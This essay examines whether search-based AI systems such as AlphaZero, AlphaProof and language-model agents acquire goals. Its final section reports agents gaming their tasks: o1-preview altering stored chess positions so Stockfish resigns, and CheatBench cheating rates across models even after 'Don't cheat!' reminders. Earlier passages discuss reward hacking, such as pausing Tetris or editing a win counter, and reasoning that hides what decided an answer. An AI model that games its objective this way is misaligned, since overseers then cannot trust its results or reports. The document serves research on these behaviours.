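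To support the further claim, the defender of Soares's view gave a second example, in which a model trained on all of humanity's data and able to output any text is put under extreme optimisation pressure never to lose at chess. Such a system could affect the world outside the game, and the defender thought it probably would. The sceptic replied that this training would just produce a language model that was also very good at chess, unless people deliberately rewarded it for things like threatening opponents.

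The defender then conceded that the example was badly specified, since a system can most easily avoid losing by never playing. Another participant recalled a program that learned to pause Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. Pausing the game was not what people wanted, but it required no power over anyone. What a system with wide scope does to satisfy an objective therefore depends a good deal on the exact objective, even if that objective is about chess.

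The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected to a different part of Soares's claim. He argued that a system may be good at answering "Which action would maximize the expected amount of X?" without wanting X. One could test this by asking it about Y instead. If it answers equally well, with no leftover preference for X, it has a general skill at working out consequences, and the person asking decides what that skill is used for. Soares had argued elsewhere that nobody can write out a whole plan for a complicated project in advance, but a commenter pointed out that people could ask the system again whenever circumstances changed.

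Christiano said that arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants. If "wanting X" only means proposing good ways to get X on request, people can change what the system wants by changing the request. He thought it was a sleight of hand to define wanting this weakly and then conclude that the system would undermine its makers' safety measures. Another commenter similarly distinguished being able to pursue goals from having a goal. A person can pursue many goals for a while without devoting their life to one.

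AlphaZero's search code passes Christiano's test, but its networks do not, because after the score changes their estimates still reflect the old one until someone retrains them. This leftover preference has never led the program to resist retraining, which it cannot represent.

Soares can reply to Christiano, because he also holds that a system trained to achieve X may end up wanting something other than X. Asking it for Y would then redirect its skill but might not replace the goal it acquired in training. We can't test this with chess programs either, because any goal their networks acquired would be about chess positions.

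### The argument from productive desires

Soares and his critics agree that any goals a chess program has concern only the board. In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Jebari and Lundborg (2020) went further, arguing that such a program could never acquire wider goals through its own improvement. They were arguing against a scenario they attribute to Bostrom, in which a specialised AI becomes a general agent as a by-product of getting better at its task.

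Their first premise is that action requires both beliefs and desires. Better beliefs do not supply a desire, just as a better map does not supply a destination. On their account, it is right to attribute a desire to a machine when doing so helps predict what it will do. They do not assume that the machine feels anything.

Their second premise is that general agency, the ability to act in diverse situations, requires what they call productive desires. A desire is productive to the extent that it can direct behaviour in diverse situations, typically by combining with beliefs to produce new desires. For example, a hungry rabbit that learns there is salad nearby comes to want to eat it. AlphaZero, on their account, desires only to arrange the pieces on a digital chessboard into a winning position. If it had the more productive desire to win chess matches, and enough knowledge of the world, it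 would try to persuade people to play against it.

The third premise concerns where desires come from. A person who wrongly believes that it is raining can correct the belief by looking out of the window, but nothing they see there can show them what to want. Jebari and Lundborg conclude that an agent can derive new desires only from those it already has, unless something external, such as a programmer or natural selection, supplies them.

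Fourth, a derived goal cannot lead to any goal that its source could not. AlphaZero can derive the goal of moving a pawn from d2 to d3 from the goal of reaching a winning position, but it cannot derive the goal of winning from the goal of moving the pawn. It can therefore never arrive at the goal of making paperclips or acquiring computers, however good at chess it becomes. By contrast, an AI with the goal of making paperclips could acquire the goal of beating AlphaZero if that would bring it more paperclips.

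Jebari and Lundborg do not claim that a dangerous general agent is impossible. They describe a machine called Iron Ore AI, which has a very productive desire to turn iron ore into pig iron. Its makers believe it is specialised because it is not very intelligent. As it learns more, it discovers ore under people's homes. Jebari and Lundborg think that nobody is likely to build such a machine by mistake, but they do not argue for this.

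Jebari and Lundborg also discuss an example from the physicist Max Tegmark, in which a computer earns points by guiding a character through a maze to save sheep, and a wolf can kill the character. Tegmark says that the computer learns to preserve its life. They answer that it has only learned which sequence of moves earns the most points, and would not avoid a different predator. But whether a trained program would avoid one has to be tested, and depends on how varied its training was. MuZero's results on unseen Procgen levels show that what a program learns can extend beyond the levels it trained on.

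### What training can install

Ngo replied to the published paper soon after it appeared, and some of his objections were about terminology. He pointed out that the paper misquotes a standard definition of intelligence, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, as the ability to achieve *one's own* goals in many environments. Legg and Hutter meant the ability to achieve goals in general. Under the misquoted definition, a rock whose goal was to behave like a rock would be superintelligent. Ngo also preferred to say that thermostats and robot vacuum cleaners have no desires, rather than unproductive ones, but he did not think the distinction mattered much.

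His main objection is that the third premise leaves out training. An agent can acquire a desire by working out that something would help it get what it already wants, but a change to the agent itself, such as training, can also give it a new desire. Before a network learns the video game StarCraft, it has random weights and no desires. After training, it wants to win, if it wants anything, and it did not reason its way to this from an earlier desire. If desires could come only from earlier desires, it would be hard to explain how such a system got its first one.

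Jebari and Lundborg could answer that training counts as an external influence, like a programmer. Their conclusion would then be true but would rule out very little, because developers expect to create more general systems by training them. If one instead treats the network and its training procedure as a single agent, that agent does acquire desires it could not have derived, and the third premise is false. Ngo argued that the difference between an agent that becomes general by itself and one that people make general by accident depends largely on where one draws the boundary of the agent.

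The passage from Bostrom that Jebari and Lundborg quote supports Ngo's reading. In it, Bostrom warns that agent-like behaviour might emerge "spontaneously and haphazardly from the implementation of powerful search processes". A search process such as simulated evolution tries many candidate programs and keeps the best, so it can produce an agent without being one or having any desires, as can gradient descent.

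A commenter under Ngo's reply complained that the paper leaves out mesa-optimisers and systems like GPT-3, which might learn to act like agents by learning to predict what people write. The commenter also thought Iron Ore AI made the argument circular. If any system that turns out to be dangerous must have had a productive desire all along, the theory can't be used to identify dangerous systems in advance.

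Another commenter still found the idea of productive desires useful, and compared two robots that twitch. One twitches because its code makes it twitch, while the other tries to twitch as many times as possible before something destroys it. Only the second has a reason to protect itself. Ngo agreed that there is a continuum, but thought it runs from having no goal to having one.

Jebari and Lundborg's conclusion holds for AlphaZero as DeepMind built it. A faster computer or more games of chess would not give it a desire for anything outside chess. But its model, available moves and training data are enough to explain this, without a general theory of desire.

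The fourth premise also has a problem that Ngo did not raise. Jebari and Lundborg consider the objection that an automated lawn mower might learn that fallen sticks block its path and then remove the tree that drops them. They reply that real machines follow much narrower rules than people imagine, such as changing direction after a bump. That is a good answer for a robot vacuum cleaner, but AlphaZero has no fixed rule about which moves to make and will choose any available action that its search rates highly enough.

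Suppose engineers gave AlphaZero a model of the computer it runs on, along with commands for ending other programs and editing the file that stores the board, but left the score for a win unchanged. They would have to retrain the networks to evaluate these new situations, but the search could then select such commands whenever it predicted that they led to a win. By Jebari and Lundborg's definition, the program's desire would have become far more productive, although the desire itself would be the same.

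The exact meaning of the score would also begin to matter if AlphaZero's model and commands included the file that records the result. Omohundro described a chess robot that counts its wins in memory. If its utility function refers to the counter, the robot can increase the counter without playing. He thought this problem does not arise if the function refers to games in the world. In the real AlphaZero, the search can change the recorded result only by playing chess, so the engineers never had to decide whether the score referred to the record or to the game itself.

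## Search in language models: added tree search and reasoning in text

AlphaZero stays inside its game because its model, its moves and its training data contain nothing else. A language model has no such boundary, since it works with text and people write about almost everything. Given some text, the network outputs a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. A program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole answer is

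P(answer) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

where every factor also depends on the question. A language model is therefore a policy whose actions are tokens, and nothing in this procedure compares one possible answer with another. People can add a search program that makes the comparison, as they did in AlphaZero. The model might also compare options in the text it writes, or inside the network before it picks a token.

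### What AlphaZero's recipe needs

AlphaZero's method works when the possible actions are few enough to list, a reliable model predicts what each action leads to, and checking the outcome takes little compute.

| | Chess | A proof in the formal language Lean | An open question in ordinary language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | About 30 legal moves | Proof steps that a network suggests | Any continuation of the text |
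| Model | The rules | Lean computes what each step leaves to prove | The language model's own guesses |
| Outcome | The rules give the result | Lean accepts or rejects the proof | Often a matter of judgement |

A model that chooses among 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of 1,000 tokens, compared with about 10¹¹⁸ final positions in a full tree of 40-move chess games. This number alone doesn't rule out search, because a good policy gives nearly all of the possible answers a negligible probability. A bigger difficulty is that one token is rarely a meaningful step. Writing "the" instead of "a" usually doesn't change the argument, so whoever designs the search has to decide where one step of an argument ends and the next begins.

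Predicting what the text will look like after the next token is trivial, but a search also requires a way to judge whether the new step is correct, or what would happen if somebody acted on it. Neither can be determined from the text. Some outcomes are still easy to check: a program can compare the answer to a sum with the right number, or run code on test cases. It cannot check a business plan in the same way.

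### AlphaProof: mathematics as a game

AlphaProof meets all three conditions by working in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. DeepMind announced AlphaProof in July 2024 and described it in *Nature* in November 2025.

In AlphaProof's version of the game, a position is whatever remains to be proved, a move is an instruction called a tactic, and the player wins when nothing remains. Suppose the goal is to prove that 0 + n = n for every natural number n. Lean's definition of addition gives n + 0 = n directly, but not 0 + n = n. A tactic called induction replaces the goal with two smaller ones: that 0 + 0 = 0, and that if 0 + n = n, then 0 + (n + 1) = n + 1.

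AlphaProof's network reads the current goals, suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof will take. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a DeepMind paper about a collection of research-level problems, reports that the network has 3 billion weights, about a hundred times as many as AlphaZero's. Because a tactic can include any formula, the legal tactics cannot all be listed, and the search can choose only among those the network has suggested. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) notes that proof search cannot succeed unless the model produces good steps.

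The tree search resembles AlphaZero's, with a change for tactics that split a goal. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that induction creates an "AND node", where the program must prove every part. The search first works on the part that looks hardest, and the longest branch determines the value, so if one part needs one more step and the other needs four, the value corresponds to four steps. Chess has a similar structure, since a move wins by force only if it wins against every reply, and the hardest subgoal in a proof corresponds to the opponent's best reply.

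AlphaProof started from a language model already trained on text, whereas AlphaZero started from random weights. DeepMind first trained the model to imitate the next tactic in proofs that people had written. The model then learned by reinforcement from each of its own proofs that Lean accepted. People had written too few formal problems for this stage, so DeepMind had a version of Gemini translate about a million informally written problems into Lean. Nature Asia (2025) reports that this produced 80 million formal statements, so each problem presumably had many translations. Even a wrong translation could provide practice, because AlphaProof tried to disprove statements as well as prove them.

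AlphaProof also kept training during the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. For each hard problem, it generated variations, tried to prove them and learned from the successes until it could solve the original. AlphaProof can learn a single problem by trial and error, as MuZero learned a single game, because a failed proof uses only computing time.

According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Neither program solved the two combinatorics problems. People had first translated the problems into Lean. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants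 had two sessions of four and a half hours.

AlphaProof is close to the non-agentic theorem-prover that Yudkowsky thought plausible in 2021. It has an objective, an exact model and an explicit search, and its only action is to write lines of Lean.

Lean checks a proof against the statement as written, which may not be what its writer meant. *Formal Conjectures* reports 291 corrections to statements in its collection that did not match the intended mathematics. DeepMind runs AlphaProof on new entries partly to find such errors, since an unexpectedly easy proof or disproof often reveals one. As in the example of chess with faulty scoring code, AlphaProof works on the statement as written, and it cannot detect a difference from the intended one because the intention does not appear in Lean.

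### Board games played in text

In AlphaProof, Lean supplies the model of the environment. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model could supply one. The researchers trained a transformer with 2.7 billion weights on text records of chess, Connect Four, Hex and a version of chess with shuffled starting positions. The transformer can write out the position that follows a given move. It can also list the legal moves, estimate the chance of winning with each, and name the best one. It learned these estimates from Stockfish and similar programs. A single network thus serves as environment model, value function and policy.

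The model wrote the correct next position 99.6% of the time even when given random chess positions unlike any from real games. Only about 10% of the positions in its test games had appeared in its training data, and almost none of the positions between moves 20 and 50 had.

In what Schultz and colleagues call external search, ordinary code runs a Monte Carlo tree search and gets every position, legal move and value from the language model. If the model's output breaks the required format, the search gives that position a value of minus infinity and avoids it. Output that is correctly formatted but false would still pass this check.

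| Simulations per move | Estimated chess rating |
|---|---|
| None | 2923 |
| 100 | 2988 |
| 250 | 3088 |
| 500 | 3131 |
| 1,000 | 3157 |
| 2,000 | 3209 |

Each doubling from 250 simulations upwards added about 40 rating points. The ratings are rough because the program is too slow to play at the time limits used for the rating scale.

Internal search uses no outside program. Schultz and colleagues trained the model to write out a small minimax tree as text before choosing a move, including the moves, the replies and the values carried back to the top. In one position, the model first rated a move to d6 highest. It then wrote out its three best candidates with the positions they led to, and switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move. The model produced a tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time, and it played better when asked for larger trees.

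Here the weights store a procedure for searching, which the network carries out in text, whereas in amortised search they store only the results. The network learned this procedure from training examples that demonstrated every step, so it was neither hand-coded nor spontaneous.

Schultz and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs a great deal of game data and a strong program to label it. They leave open how to design a good value function for general conversation.

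### Rules that a language model writes

A language model can also write the rules as a computer program and leave the planning to a conventional search. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a description of a game and records of five random playthroughs. Gemini wrote a Python program that lists the legal moves, computes the next position and detects the end of the game. Automatic tests compared the program's predictions with the records, and Gemini fixed errors until every test passed or its budget ran out. A tree search then used the program to choose moves, running 1,000 simulations for each one.

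Lehrach and colleagues tested this method on ten games, four of which they had invented so that the games could not have been in Gemini's training data. In the five games without hidden information, tree search using rules written by Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the same model playing directly, and did about as well as a search using the true rules.

The method worked poorly on gin rummy, a card game with several stages of scoring. After 500 attempts to write and repair it, the program passed only about three-quarters of the tests on new data. If each simulated step were right 75% of the time, independently of the others, ten steps in a row would all be right only about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). The search still beat Gemini at gin rummy, but only because Gemini often failed to produce a valid move. The search lost to Gemini at Hand of War, an invented card game, although the program for that game passed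 98% of the tests. An accurate model is evidently not enough when the search must also infer an opponent's cards.

*Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) trains smaller models to write such programs, and notes that a tree search can use one immediately if the code is correct. This removes one of AlphaZero's limits, its dependence on people to write the rules, but the rules must still fit in a program. Nobody could write down everything that might happen in one of Soares's long engineering projects and test it against five records of random play.

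Search can also work without a tree or a simulated future. DeepMind's FunSearch had a language model propose short programs for a mathematical problem. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes how FunSearch combined the model with an evolutionary search and an automatic evaluator. The evaluator scored each program, and the best ones served as examples for the next proposals. FunSearch and AlphaProof both use an automatic check.

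### Where DeepSeek's tree search failed

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried tree search both with and without such a check on every step. *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren and colleagues, 2025) combined Monte Carlo tree search with reinforcement learning for proofs in Lean, and the model was rewarded when Lean accepted its proof. In January 2025, DeepSeek published a report on R1, a reasoning model (a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before it answers). The report briefly describes two approaches that had not worked.

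DeepSeek tried a tree search inspired by AlphaGo and AlphaZero. It had the model divide its solutions into marked steps, searched over the steps with guidance from a value network, and trained both the model and the value network on the results. Because there were so many possible continuations, the researchers limited how many the search could add at each point, and the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. They also found it hard to train a network to evaluate unfinished solutions, and its errors misdirected the search. DeepSeek's report concludes that tree search can improve answers when it uses a value network trained in advance, but DeepSeek could not reproduce AlphaZero's cycle of repeated improvement.

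The other was to reward each step of a solution separately. Steps in general reasoning were hard to define and hard to check. If another network judged the steps, the model could learn to exploit that network's mistakes. An attacker trained against KataGo's value network could exploit its mistakes in the same way.

DeepSeek's successful method was much simpler. The model writes several complete answers to a question, and a program checks each one, for instance by comparing the final number with the known solution. Each answer then gets a score relative to its group:

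advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose one of four answers is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43 = 1.7, and each wrong one gets −0.6. Training raises the probability of every token in the right answer, including those in useless steps, and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong answers. If all four answers are wrong, the model learns nothing from them, much as MuZero learned nothing from Montezuma's Revenge.

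Trained with this method and given no examples of good reasoning to imitate, a version called R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on the 2024 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its chains of thought grew longer during training, and it began to reconsider earlier steps. Like AlphaZero, R1-Zero learned from final results, but it did so without AlphaZero's search, value network or training target for every move.

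DeepSeek stated that its failures do not show that the other approaches can't work. The failures still fit the table of requirements above, since the company's tree search worked in Lean, where each step has a definite result, but not in ordinary text.

### Whether a chain of thought is a search

In the number puzzle Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 5 and 9 and a target of 47, a reasoning model might write that 9 + 5 is 14 and 14 × 2 is 28, which is too small. It might then go back, find that 9 × 5 is 45, and add 2 to get 47. The model tests one combination, sees that it fails and switches to another that works, so it is searching in the ordinary sense. The text serves as its memory of the search, as the tree does for AlphaZero.

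But no code makes the model try every alternative, score each one correctly or choose the best. How well it searches depends on habits it has learned, which several research groups have measured.

In 2025, Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues gave two small language models, Qwen and Llama, the same reinforcement learning on Countdown. Qwen improved much more. Even before this training, it often checked its work and backtracked, which Llama rarely did. When the researchers first trained Llama on examples of these habits, it then improved about as much as Qwen from reinforcement learning, even if the examples ended in wrong answers. Reinforcement learning apparently strengthened search habits the models already had, which Qwen had presumably picked up from text.

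Backtracking is not always the best use of computation. Tian Qin and colleagues compared models that backtrack within one long answer with models that make many separate attempts, using equal computation for both. Separate attempts did better on Countdown, while backtracking did better on Sudoku. A model that backtracks can pursue a poor idea for too long, whereas a new attempt starts without it.

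Yang Yue and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning lets a model find solutions it could not find before. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeded, which for a success rate p has the probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model solves one problem on 30% of attempts and another on 2%. After training, it solves the first on 90% of attempts but never solves the second, so it does much better when given one attempt at each. With 100 attempts at each, however, the original model will almost certainly solve the first problem and has an 87% chance of solving the second. Yue and colleagues tested several models on mathematics and programming problems and found that the trained versions were ahead with few attempts, but the originals caught up or overtook them with many.

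This suggests the training made good approaches more likely but reduced the range of alternatives. AlphaZero's search, by contrast, still explores some moves to which its policy assigns a low probability. The models that Yue and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, and longer or more varied training may have different effects.

It is also uncertain how far the written reasoning determines the answer. In another 2025 experiment, the AI company Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions. Its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. A chain of thought can therefore leave out something that decided the answer, unlike AlphaZero's visit counts, which are the basis of its choice.

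A reasoning model's objective is easier to change than AlphaZero's. If the target in the puzzle becomes 43, the model can use the same skill to find 9 × 5 − 2 without retraining. This comes close to the general ability Christiano described. Training may still leave the model with a tendency of its own, such as producing whatever passes an automatic check, and a new request would not necessarily remove it.

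### Planning ahead inside the network

Besides writing out alternatives, a language model might plan before it writes. In March 2025, Anthropic published a study of what happens inside its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, including when it writes rhyming verse. The researchers gave it a first line ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". It could have written the second line word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end.

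Instead, they found internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active before the model began the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line leading up to "green", although that word did not rhyme. The planned word therefore influenced the words before it.

This resembles the evidence from Leela's chess network, where information about a later move influences the present one. Since two candidate words were active together, the model may also compare alternatives to some extent. But choosing a rhyme and working towards it is a short plan whose success is easy to check. The researchers said their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the method can't show how often such planning occurs.

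A transformer runs through its layers once per token, which limits how many steps it can plan before it writes something. A reasoning model can get around this limit by writing an intermediate result and reading it back. Its longest plans are therefore likely to depend on text, though the text may not describe them fully.

### Long attempts without a search program

AlphaProof's success did not show that a theorem-prover needs tree search. In December 2024, *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* could cite no systematic comparison between searching step by step and generating whole proofs. Later provers included both designs. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes Aristotle, Harmonic's system, which uses Monte Carlo tree search and reached gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026), by contrast, describes a general programming agent that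 has tools for using Lean and solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates.

Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *h1*. Their program, h1, lets a general language model edit a Lean file, shows it the errors and lets it try again. When Lean rejects a finished attempt, the model summarises what it has proved and which ideas failed, then continues from there. The program doesn't tell the model to split up the problem and keeps no tree of alternatives.

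They used 100 problems from *Formal Conjectures* for which mathematicians already had informal solutions.

| System | Spending limit per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof, with tree search only | Not stated | 50 |
| h1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash | About $0.30 | 50 |
| h1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash | $4.89 | 64 |
| DeepMind's later prover agent | $100 | 66 |
| h1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro | $25 | 66 |
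| h1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro | $150 | 73 |

With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 solved 78. It also solved all six problems from the 2026 olympiad and settled eight of 236 problems the collection listed as open.

The comparison with AlphaProof is not a clean test of tree search. AlphaProof has a small, specialised network, and in this test it did not train on variations of each problem. The general models are newer and may have been trained on some of the informal solutions. Moalla and colleagues made fairer comparisons by using the same language model in different programs. On 672 Putnam problems, a single attempt by h1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 598, at an average cost of $1.08. Goedel-Architect, which plans a proof and assigns its parts to separate agents, solved 597 with the same model in the best of four attempts, at $1.47. This is evidence against the need for engineers to impose a plan, but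 it does not test Monte Carlo tree search.

In another comparison, however, the more structured program did better. *LeanMarathon* (2026) presents a program that turned seven theorems from two research papers into checked Lean proofs, while Aristotle, the less structured one, failed on both papers after tens of hours. This comparison is weak evidence about either design because LeanMarathon's developers chose the papers and ran the test themselves.

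Longer attempts clearly help in h1. One successful attempt went through 1,123 rounds of summary and revision, and another took 95 hours. On five open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, extending a single attempt could be cheaper than starting again. So operators of language models now have the kind of adjustable setting that worried Yudkowsky, at least for problems whose answers can be checked reliably.

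The change also leaves no separate search code for people to delete, unlike in AlphaZero. In h1, the outside program only passes on errors and requests another attempt, so the language model determines which approach to try and when to abandon it. People could still limit the number of attempts or remove Lean.

### What is known about the strongest systems

The designs of AlphaProof and h1 are public, but a program like h1 sends requests to a commercial model whose workings are largely secret. The companies that sell the strongest models have said that reinforcement learning and longer thinking improve them. As far as is publicly known, they have not fully explained how they train the chain of thought, or whether their servers generate several hidden attempts and select among them. Google has said that Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini models, develops several ideas in parallel and can combine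 them, but it has not published how the system scores the ideas or decides which to keep.

Even the identity of a model can be secret. Moalla and colleagues could not find out which language model DeepMind's prover agent used. They inferred that it was Gemini 3.1 Pro because the agent appeared to be connected to another DeepMind system.

Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any of the leading general models of 2026 uses a tree search like AlphaZero's. Good results from longer thinking don't show which method a model uses, because a single long chain of thought, many parallel attempts and a tree search can all improve with more computation. By contrast, AlphaZero's developers published its selection formula and number of simulations, so anyone could work out how it chose a move.

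## Language-model agents that can act outside the task

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when another program carries out the commands it writes, adds the results to the model's input and runs the model again. An agent that plays chess with access to a whole computer can move pieces, but it can also read files, start other programs and change data that the game depends on.

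AlphaZero's networks learned only from chess positions, whereas a language model has learned from text about chess, operating systems and people who cheat at games. The language model may therefore have some of the strategic awareness that Carlsmith describes, at least when it uses this knowledge to choose its actions.

A language-model agent has a less definite objective than AlphaZero, whose engineers wrote the score for finished games in code. The agent receives its task as a sentence in a prompt, and its training determines how it interprets that sentence. Training may also have left it with tendencies that nobody asked for, such as agreeing with users.

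| | AlphaZero | A language-model agent told to win at chess |
|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | Legal moves | Any command the computer accepts |
| Knowledge | Chess positions | Text on almost every subject, and whatever it finds on the computer |
| Objective | A score for finished games, written in code | A sentence, and whatever tendencies training left behind |
| Comparison of options | A tree search that anyone can inspect | Partly in written reasoning, otherwise mostly unknown |

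### Palisade's chess experiment

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, tested what language models do when they cannot win at chess by playing fairly. According to Time magazine, Palisade had seven models play hundreds of games against Stockfish between 10 January and 13 February 2025. None of the models was nearly strong enough to beat Stockfish.

Morris (2025) reports in *Sore loser* that the models played Black and entered their moves through a command line that could also run other commands. Before each move, they could reason in a text box that the researchers could read. The news site The Decoder gives the task as "Your task is to win against a powerful chess engine".

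OpenAI's o1-preview tried to win 37% of its games by interfering with them, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 11%. Some attempts used Stockfish to choose the model's moves, and others changed the game's files. In one losing position, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly", and then altered the stored position so that Stockfish resigned.

Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6% of its games and about one in six of its attempts. The other five models never interfered unless the researchers gave them a hint. They included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had not had large-scale reinforcement learning, but also OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, which were newer reasoning models than o1-preview. But *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a paper on a different experiment, lists OpenAI's o3, a later model, among those that interfered in Palisade's study.

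These percentages are approximate. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told Time that companies often change their models without telling users, so the same test might give different results later. In preliminary tests, o1-preview had interfered more often. The researchers left those results out when the rate fell, which they suspected was because OpenAI had tightened its safeguards. They also thought they had underestimated R1, because its servers were overloaded and it had less time to think.

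AlphaZero could not have done any of this, because its search can select only legal moves. A language model has already learned roughly what computer commands do, so Palisade's researchers only had to give it a command line.

Palisade's instruction to the models did not specify whether winning meant playing a winning game or producing a record of one. Omohundro's robot that counts its own wins has the same ambiguity.

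Even so, o1-preview did not behave like a program that maximises its chance of a recorded win. It had almost no chance of beating Stockfish by ordinary play, but its attempts at interference worked about 16% of the time. A maximiser that had this information would have tried to interfere in every game. In the 63% of games where o1-preview made no attempt, it may not have found the opportunity, or may have found it and played on anyway.

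### Whether the prompt invited it

In *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*, López quotes the biologist Carl Bergstrom, who called it wild anthropomorphism to give a model a task and then accuse it of cheating when it solves the task with the moves available to it. López adds that it would be different if the researchers had told the models to follow the rules of chess and the models had broken them anyway.

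In an online exchange with one of the researchers, another critic argued that changing a game file is often legitimate. A programmer might change one to test whether Stockfish resigns when it should. The models had unusually wide access to the computer, a prompt that encouraged them to look around and an opponent they could not beat, so they could reasonably have treated the task as a computer puzzle.

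The researcher conceded that the situation was somewhat ambiguous, but replied that almost all chess games have well-defined rules and that the models know them. He also pointed out that most of the models had not interfered. The critic answered that chess always has rules, so their existence cannot show whether a particular task is a game of chess or a puzzle that contains one.

According to The Decoder, Palisade's researchers suspected that calling the opponent "powerful" might have been enough to make o1-preview start manipulating files. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested a similar idea in three other two-player games, including Battleship, with prompts that described the opponent as very weak, very capable or cutting-edge. For most models, this changed the rate of interference by less than one standard error, a difference chance could easily produce. The games and models were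 different, so Palisade's guess may still be right about o1-preview.

Changing the stated purpose of the game seems to matter more. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of tests from the Center for AI Safety, repeated a chess test by Dean Valentine in which the prompt asked agents to beat the best current chess algorithms. The agents cheated much less often when the prompt instead asked them to demonstrate their chess ability with other players. An agent that uses one engine to beat another has arguably done what the first prompt asked, but it hasn't demonstrated any ability of its own.

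The objection is therefore a serious one for Palisade's original test, but it does not explain all such behaviour. Phan and colleagues designed CheatBench so that an ordinary reader would understand that the agent should do the work itself. They compare this to a job interview, where the interviewer need not list every forbidden form of help. In the board-game tests, an agent plays chess or Go from a favourable position against another language model, and can come across a way to consult a strong engine. The agent counts as cheating only if it tries to use the engine, not if it merely finds a way to do so.

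| Agent's model | Developer | Cheating in board games | Overall score across ten kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 0% | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 2% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 25% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 34% | 70% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 50% | 39% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | 82% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 93% | 75% |
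| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 100% | 78% |

Several agents nearly always tried to get outside help, even though they started with an advantage and their opponent was beatable. So agents can seek outside help even when the task is possible.

Phan and colleagues also added explicit reminders, such as "Don't cheat!" These reduced cheating but did not end it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored higher after a reminder to submit its own work. By López's standard, cheating that continues after such an instruction is a problem with the model, not only the prompt.

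### Chess programs as a model of wanting

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares use chess programs to explain what it would mean for an AI to want something. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a critical blog post, summarises them as arguing that people can reason about advanced AI as though it had desires, whether or not it does. Adler's review of the book explains their Stockfish example. People can predict that Stockfish will beat them without being able to predict its moves, just as they can predict that an ice cube will melt in a cup of water without following each molecule.

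According to the book, we could likewise predict that a superintelligence would succeed without being able to predict how. If so, we would expect more capable agents to reach their goals more reliably, and to work around rules that get in the way unless following those rules is one of their goals. On this account, o1-preview treated the rules of chess as another obstacle.

Soares's standard for wanting an outcome, however, is reaching it despite many obstacles. By that standard, o1-preview hardly wanted to win, since its interference produced a win in only 6% of games. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that their prediction is about much stronger systems, so it matters whether such interference becomes more common as models improve.

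CheatBench offers some evidence that it does. On matched tasks outside board games, two models from 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less often than GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Part of the reason is simply ability, because an agent can only use an opportunity that it finds:

P(cheating) = P(finding an opportunity) × P(using it | finding it)

Suppose an agent finds an opportunity to cheat in 40% of tasks and takes it half the time, so it cheats in 20% of them. A more capable agent that finds one in 90% of tasks and is just as willing to take it will cheat in 45%. Phan and colleagues found that the older models noticed fewer of the planted clues and also used the ones they noticed less often.

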